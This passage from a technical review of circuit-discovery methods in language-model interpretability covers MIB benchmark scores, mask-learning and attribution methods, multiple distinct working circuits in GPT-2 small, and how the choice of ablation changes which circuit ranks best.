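| Integer program | 2.60 | 0.072 |
| Resampling filter | 2.76 | 0.147 |
| Ratio rule | – | 0.069 |
| Integer program and filter | 2.75 | 0.146 |
| Integer program and ratio rule | – | 0.068 |

Only the filter improved CPR, by 6%, but it doubled CMD. The integer program found sets of edges with much higher total scores, but their faithfulness was hardly better. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are too far from the edges' true importance for an optimal selection to help much. The program also scales badly with the number of edges, so they left Llama out of these tests.

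On the public test prompts, the chosen combinations raised average CPR from 2.54 to 2.56 but worsened average CMD from 0.075 to 0.077. These differences are too small to support the paper's claim that its circuits are more faithful.

### Combining methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, combined several methods. One entry averaged the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. A second used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning and trained the mask for 1,000 steps. A third averaged all four sets of scores. On the private prompts of the three pairs they entered, the third entry raised average CPR, which rewards overshoot, from 1.59 to 1.83. Average CMD, which penalises overshoot, stayed at 0.03, although they had tuned for both measures.

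Arad and colleagues credit the shared-task entries with notable gains, but their tables seem to compare scores from different test sets. They give EAP-IG a CPR of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16 on the three pairs, which Mondorf and colleagues list as public-test results from the original benchmark paper. On the private prompts, Mondorf and colleagues report 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 for EAP-IG. The entry from Nikankin and colleagues scored 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04 on those prompts, so it did not beat EAP-IG on any pair. Its CMD matched EAP-IG's on the two IOI pairs and was worse on MCQA, at 0.08 against 0.05.

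### The new leader of 2026

In September 2026, edge circuits from Matryoshka attribution (MAttr) topped the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6. The runner-up had 1.95. MAttr learns a mask, but it needs no size penalty and gives a full ranking of the edges in one training run:

1. Pick a circuit size k at random.
2. Turn the learned scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher values for higher scores.
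3. Run the model with each edge carrying a mixture of its clean and counterfactual values.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to raise the logit difference.

The method uses the same scores for every circuit size, so smaller circuits are nested in larger ones. It picks the circuit size and the prompt at random, but not the edges to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also tried sampling node circuits at random by adding Gumbel noise to a version with binary masks. Average CPR on the validation prompts fell from 1.96 to about 1.62. Like the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this suggests that randomly sampling subgraphs contributes little to the success of learned masks.

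The next table compares edge circuits on the validation prompts. Compactness, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose alongside CPR, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still scores the right answer above the counterfactual one. This share is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as sizes from 10% to 100%.

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes per task |
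|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 | 500–5,000 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 | 5,000 |
| MAttr | 6.59 | 0.83 | 5,000 |
| MAttr, mostly small k | 6.29 | 0.92 | 5,000 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling (three pairs) | 1.01 | 0.93 | 7,000–114,000 |

MAttr's CPR is four times that of EAP-IG, but its circuits preserve the right answer less often than EAP-IG's when small circuits are given more weight. Sampling the circuit size k from a logarithmic distribution closes most of that gap.

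The shared-task tables omit Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), the mask method of Li and Janson, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues list it only for IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen and for MCQA in Qwen. Its CPR on these is 0.96, 0.98 and 1.08, compared with 2.02, 1.64 and 1.15 for EAP-IG. UGS ranks lower because it trains its circuits to match the full model, and a method that matched the model perfectly at every circuit size would have a CPR of about 1. Its compactness is as good as EAP-IG's on the same task-model pairs.

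The same reasoning counts against the leading method, MAttr. Its edge circuits for IOI in GPT-2 have a CPR of 10.59, so their CMD must be at least 9.6, more than ten times that of a random ranking. Such circuits show which components help the model but not how it behaves.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) made this criticism in October, in *Slaying the Hydra*. For MAttr's published node circuits, they split the area under the curve into the parts below and above 1, and found that most of MAttr's lead came from the part above. They also propose JuntaLearner, which does sample subgraphs. It draws sets of attention heads, patches each set with counterfactual values, and makes the heads in the most damaging sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can fall in the same set, and shrink during training.

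On MIB's public test prompts, one untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD than MAttr's circuits, and removing its heads hurt task performance more than removing MAttr's did. MAttr kept its lead on CPR and also did better on a faithfulness score that gives more weight to small circuits. The second result counts in MAttr's favor because Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who ran the comparison, designed that score. They used one training run per pair and, for the removal tests, as few as 17 prompts on some tasks.

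Other work in 2026 used MIB without changing the ranking of the top methods. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, reports CMD and CPR comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG on the benchmark's IOI and MCQA prompts.

### What MIB leaves out

MIB tests only capability circuits. A researcher uploads one set of edge scores for each model and task, or one circuit for each of the nine sizes, and MIB averages over the test prompts. Best-of-N picks a different circuit for every prompt, so researchers cannot submit it in its usual form. MIB also has no single-prompt score such as the NDF of Wu and Barez. A method could therefore lead the table even if it fails on many individual prompts, as the hand-made IOI circuit did.

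ACDC is also missing from the shared-task tables, which may make attribution look better. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG, an attribution method, on five Pythia models. In the four larger ones, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be faithful.

Training randomness also gets little attention. On ARC Challenge in Llama, one run of MAttr's node version had a CPR of 2.99, but the average over three runs was 2.50. A team that submitted the best of several runs would benefit from luck as well as from its method.

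MIB does not equalise compute. Arad and colleagues say they did not evaluate running time, and many cells in their tables are empty because a team lacked memory or time. Extra compute helps some methods far more than others. Ten times as many training steps raised the average CPR of MAttr's node circuits from 2.06 to 2.30, whereas doubling the integration steps barely improved EAP-IG's edge circuits. A limit of 5,000 passes per task would suit both methods but rule out ACDC on IOI, even in GPT-2 small.

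## Different circuits that pass the same test

MIB scores one circuit for each method, task and size, so it cannot show whether a very different circuit would have done as well. Exhaustive search found many working circuits in tiny networks and small groups of neurons. GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to enumerate, but researchers can search it for a second working circuit that differs as much as possible from the first.

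### Searching for a second circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with DiscoGP, the mask-learning method of Yu and colleagues, using masks on edges only. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who patched edges in two directions.) DiscoGP's loss already had terms for faithfulness, completeness and size. They added one for overlap:

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(ℓ), summed over the edges of an earlier circuit

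Here σ(ℓ) is the probability of keeping an edge and |E| is the number of edges in the model. An edge that an earlier circuit used now has two penalties, one for size and one for reuse, so the search keeps it only if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than the two combined.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is small but about twice the chance level. Two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random seeds had an overlap of 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical agreement, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least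 91% accurate.

Other search methods also return varying circuits. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, and Chen and colleagues shuffled that order while keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

The circuits vary more when the test is less demanding. When Edge Pruning had to match the model's whole probability distribution on IOI, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% when it only had to favour the right answer. The accuracy test that A and B passed is similarly lenient, because a circuit can pass it with a logit difference far from the model's.

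Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are alternative mechanisms that are all active while the model runs normally, not backups that take over after damage. Their removal test casts doubt on this for A and B. Without A's edges, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. If B were a separate route, the model should have kept working. Either both circuits need something among the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of other active edges interfere with B. The completeness term also favors circuits whose removal makes the model fail, so the failure is partly a result of the training.

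### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits, and the last four circuits did not reduce that number. Among 20 random circuits of this size, there would almost certainly be no edge shared by all. The 11 edges alone gave the right answer on over 90% of prompts, so the circuits were more alike than the small overlap suggests.

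Trying subsets of those 11 edges produced a circuit that is 86.7% accurate with only three. Its three edges form a single path from the embedding to the first MLP, then to the value input of attention head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

A path this short probably works by counting names. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit the head receives no query and no key, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name more than that of the right name, which occurs only once. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to the right name and lowers its logit. If this explanation is correct, the circuit and the model produce the right name by different mechanisms.

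The next experiment removed the three edges from the full model, leaving everything else active.

| Removed from the full model | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three edges | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can lose any one of the three edges and still perform well, but removing any two ruins its performance. A search that tests one removal at a time on the full model would therefore score all three edges near zero. Losing information alone would reduce performance to 50%, the level of guessing, so the drop to 31% shows that zeroing two of the edges makes the model favour the wrong name.

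When Chen and colleagues also banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full IOI task. It did find good sparse circuits once they split the task by template, into sentences where the right name comes first and sentences where it comes second. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only when researchers treat IOI as a single task. But each half is easier, since a circuit can solve it by always picking the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice.

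### Why there might be many circuits

Their theoretical argument relies on counting. If each component that a circuit keeps adds a fixed amount to the logits, whatever else is active, then the circuit's effect is the sum of those amounts. There are far more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, so some circuits must produce nearly the same logits. With enough circuits, some of those that match will have few components in common.

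The proof shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and it assumes that they also agree with the model. There are also fewer circuits than there seem to be, because the proof counts one edge per head or MLP, for a total of 156 in GPT-2 small. Even if no component could move a logit by more than the tolerance, the guarantee would cover only about 20 prompts, with one number per prompt. The proof also assumes fixed contributions, which excludes the AND and OR interactions that made circuit search difficult.

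### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues, whose group shares an author with Chen's, tested this in June 2026 on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and should then produce the sixth. The task is the same whether the words are common or rare, so there is little reason to expect the model to use different mechanisms for the two.

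They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three prompt sets for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits. The extraction took about 736 GPU-hours.

The table gives the average overlap between circuits from the same band and from different bands. The last column gives the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remains when only the edges found in all five conditions are kept.

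| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but running ACDC again on new words from the same frequency band changes the circuit far more. In Pythia-1.4B, three circuits from the same band had only 21% to 27% of their edges in common. Yet circuits were about as accurate on the prompts used to find the other circuits from their band as on their own prompts. The ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017 in all five models.

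Circuits also worked across bands. Makou and colleagues started from the common edges and added those they labelled specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. But in every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the added edges were probably all those outside the common set, not just those unique to one band. The result still shows that the circuits transfer, but it is weaker evidence about the band-specific edges.

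Defining the core as the edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked much better than requiring an edge to appear in all five. The edges that met this looser definition closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap in the four larger models. The common edges involved most of the heads known to perform copying, such as those that attend to the previous token and those that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern.

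Besides measuring accuracy, Makou and colleagues copied the four larger models' internal activations at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The model then produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. They also ran the method on six small transformers trained to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and it correctly detected that the two rules used different components. This makes it less likely that the tests miss real differences. However, the method could not reliably detect advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or differences between the features inside a component.

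These results concern variation that arises when a search is rerun on different words, whereas Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ. There is evidence that A and B differ in their wiring and in how their edges are spread over layers, but showing that they compute the answer differently would take the same kind of swapping experiment.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

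If several circuits work, a Best-of-N rule needs a score that ranks them correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tested such scores on pairs of circuits of equal size. The sizes came from published circuits for four tasks: 963 edges for IOI, 235 for Greater-Than, 24 for Docstring and eight attention heads for completing acronyms. The paper also used ten small models with planted circuits of 72 to 587 edges.

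The study ran four search methods 30 times each per task. One of them, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges. The study measured every circuit's KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, replacing the edges outside the circuit with resampled values, means or zeros. It then measured how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on 100 new prompts, always with resampled values. For Greater-Than, it counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower KL divergence did worse on the new prompts. The table covers the four tasks with published circuits, and the losses are averages over misranked pairs only.

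| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

With zero replacement, using the score to choose between two Edge-SP circuits was not much better than chance, and the wrong choice was worse by 11.75 percentage points on average. Edge-SP also had the weakest circuits on IOI and acronyms, where they matched the model on 86% and 33% of answers, respectively, so there was probably more to lose from a wrong choice.

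To estimate how such rates affect choosing the best of ten circuits, suppose the score and the true quality are both normally distributed and ties are rare. A perfect score would pick a circuit about 1.54 standard deviations better than the average candidate. A score that misranks 13.2% of pairs would gain 1.41, one that misranks 24.4% would gain 1.11, and one that misranks 42.9% would gain only 0.34. Best-of-N still helps at the resampling rates but helps little at the zero-replacement rates. Drawing more candidates does not make the score more accurate, and the winner is increasingly selected for the score's errors as well as for its quality.

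Two features of the test may make the problem look worse than it is. With resampling, the median loss was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more, so many misrankings are near-ties that a different 100 prompts might reverse. The zero-replacement rates are also partly due to a mismatch with the new prompts, which always used resampled values. A circuit that performs well with zeros but badly with resampled values therefore counts as the worse one by definition.

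The failures also occur with measures other than KL divergence. With resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs and probability difference 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL. All three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, counting each type of replacement separately.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* attributes the misranking to replacement values that disturb the components a circuit keeps. The study tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring the full model's values on some of the edges outside both circuits. This corrected the KL ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the edges and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges was enough, typically the edges into a single component. However, the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so some may have reversed the ranking by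 chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often this happens.

### The best circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues show why two ablations can disagree even when researchers know exactly how a model works. One of their examples is a tiny transformer with compiled weights that reports, at each position, the proportion of x's among the characters so far. Its attention head receives an edge directly from the input. The head uses that edge only for the token's position, which is the same for every prompt of a given length.

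If researchers replace the edge's value with one from another prompt, the position information survives and the output does not change, so the edge is not part of the circuit. If they replace the value with zero, the model loses the position and fails, so the edge is part of the circuit. Each result is correct for what its ablation tests, because the model needs the position but the position does not depend on the characters.

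This explains why ACDC did poorly on compiled models when it searched with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared the circuits found by ACDC and two other search methods with the edges that matter under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the comparison, and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the known circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine which circuit is best.

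The choice of ablation also has a large effect in GPT-2 small. In the ACDC runs of Chen and colleagues, the same threshold gave IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges under counterfactual replacement and 2,195 under zero ablation. The choice can even determine whether a difference between circuits seems real. With resampling, Makou and colleagues found that the edges they labelled band-specific helped slightly more on their own band, a statistically significant difference in all five models. With zero ablation the difference was at most 0.012, and with mean ablation it was not significant in any model.

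In a Best-of-N search, what counts as the best circuit therefore depends on the ablation. Ten candidates ranked with zero ablation may have a different winner from the same ten ranked with resample ablation. Averaging the two scores would combine measurements of different things, but researchers can rank the candidates under one ablation and report how the winner does under another.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

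A faithfulness score of 0.8 does not show how easy that score is to reach. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with statistical tests. One checks whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits from the same model. Another checks whether removing the proposed circuit damages the model more than removing a random one. A third adds random edges to the circuit and checks whether each original edge matters more than the added ones.

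They also wrote stricter tests. In one, the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the prompts. Of the six circuits they examined, those compiled into a model met the strict standards, while those that researchers had found in trained models met the criteria to differing degrees.

Later work has kept a simpler form of the random comparison. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and all 75 beat every random circuit they were compared with. A circuit better than only 97% of random circuits would do this about 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that each circuit is in the top 3%. Makou and colleagues also followed Miller and colleagues' advice to test circuits of edges by ablating edges, and used that group's software.

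But the top 3% of all possible circuits is an enormous number, and surely includes both A and B. The comparison can be used to reject a circuit that works no better than chance, but not to choose between two circuits that both work. The other circuits that the same search returns are a better reference for that choice.

### Cores, new prompts and sets of circuits

Researchers who find several working circuits can report the edges that the circuits share. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is usually too strict. Suppose a model has two interchangeable edges and each run of a search keeps one of them at random. Three runs all keep the same edge 25% of the time, so the intersection usually contains neither edge, although the behaviour needs one of them. A majority vote over the three runs always keeps exactly one. With three interchangeable edges, though, the three runs keep three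 different edges 22% of the time, and the majority vote then keeps none of them.

In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while the majority core recovered nearly all of it. Majority voting over repeated runs within a band also raised accuracy by about five points. The 66 edges that Wu and Barez found in all seven of their circuits for one sentence are a strict intersection, so they may leave out parts that the behaviour needs. A core must therefore pass its own faithfulness test, as the 11 edges of Chen and colleagues did. Even a core that passes can mislead, since three of those edges alone pass fairly well, probably by counting names.

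Testing on new prompts guards against choosing a circuit that did well on the selection prompts by chance. It does not correct for the effects of the ablation if the new test uses the same one. It also does not show that the circuit works the way the model does, because a circuit can give the model's answers for different reasons, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* acknowledges. On new prompts, the published Docstring circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and the circuits from ACDC and Edge-SP did slightly better.

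Researchers can also report the whole set of circuits, with the share of runs in which each edge appears. This shows which edges depend on the run, which a single circuit cannot show. But the set also depends on the search that produced it. The 20 penalised IOI circuits together used 7,382 edges, or 23% of GPT-2 small, and the twentieth still added 141 new ones. Random circuits of the same sizes would have covered about 14,300 edges, so the search favours part of the model. Without the overlap penalty, 20 runs used 6,560 edges, and 20 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 11 with the penalty. The size of the shared core therefore depends on the penalty too.
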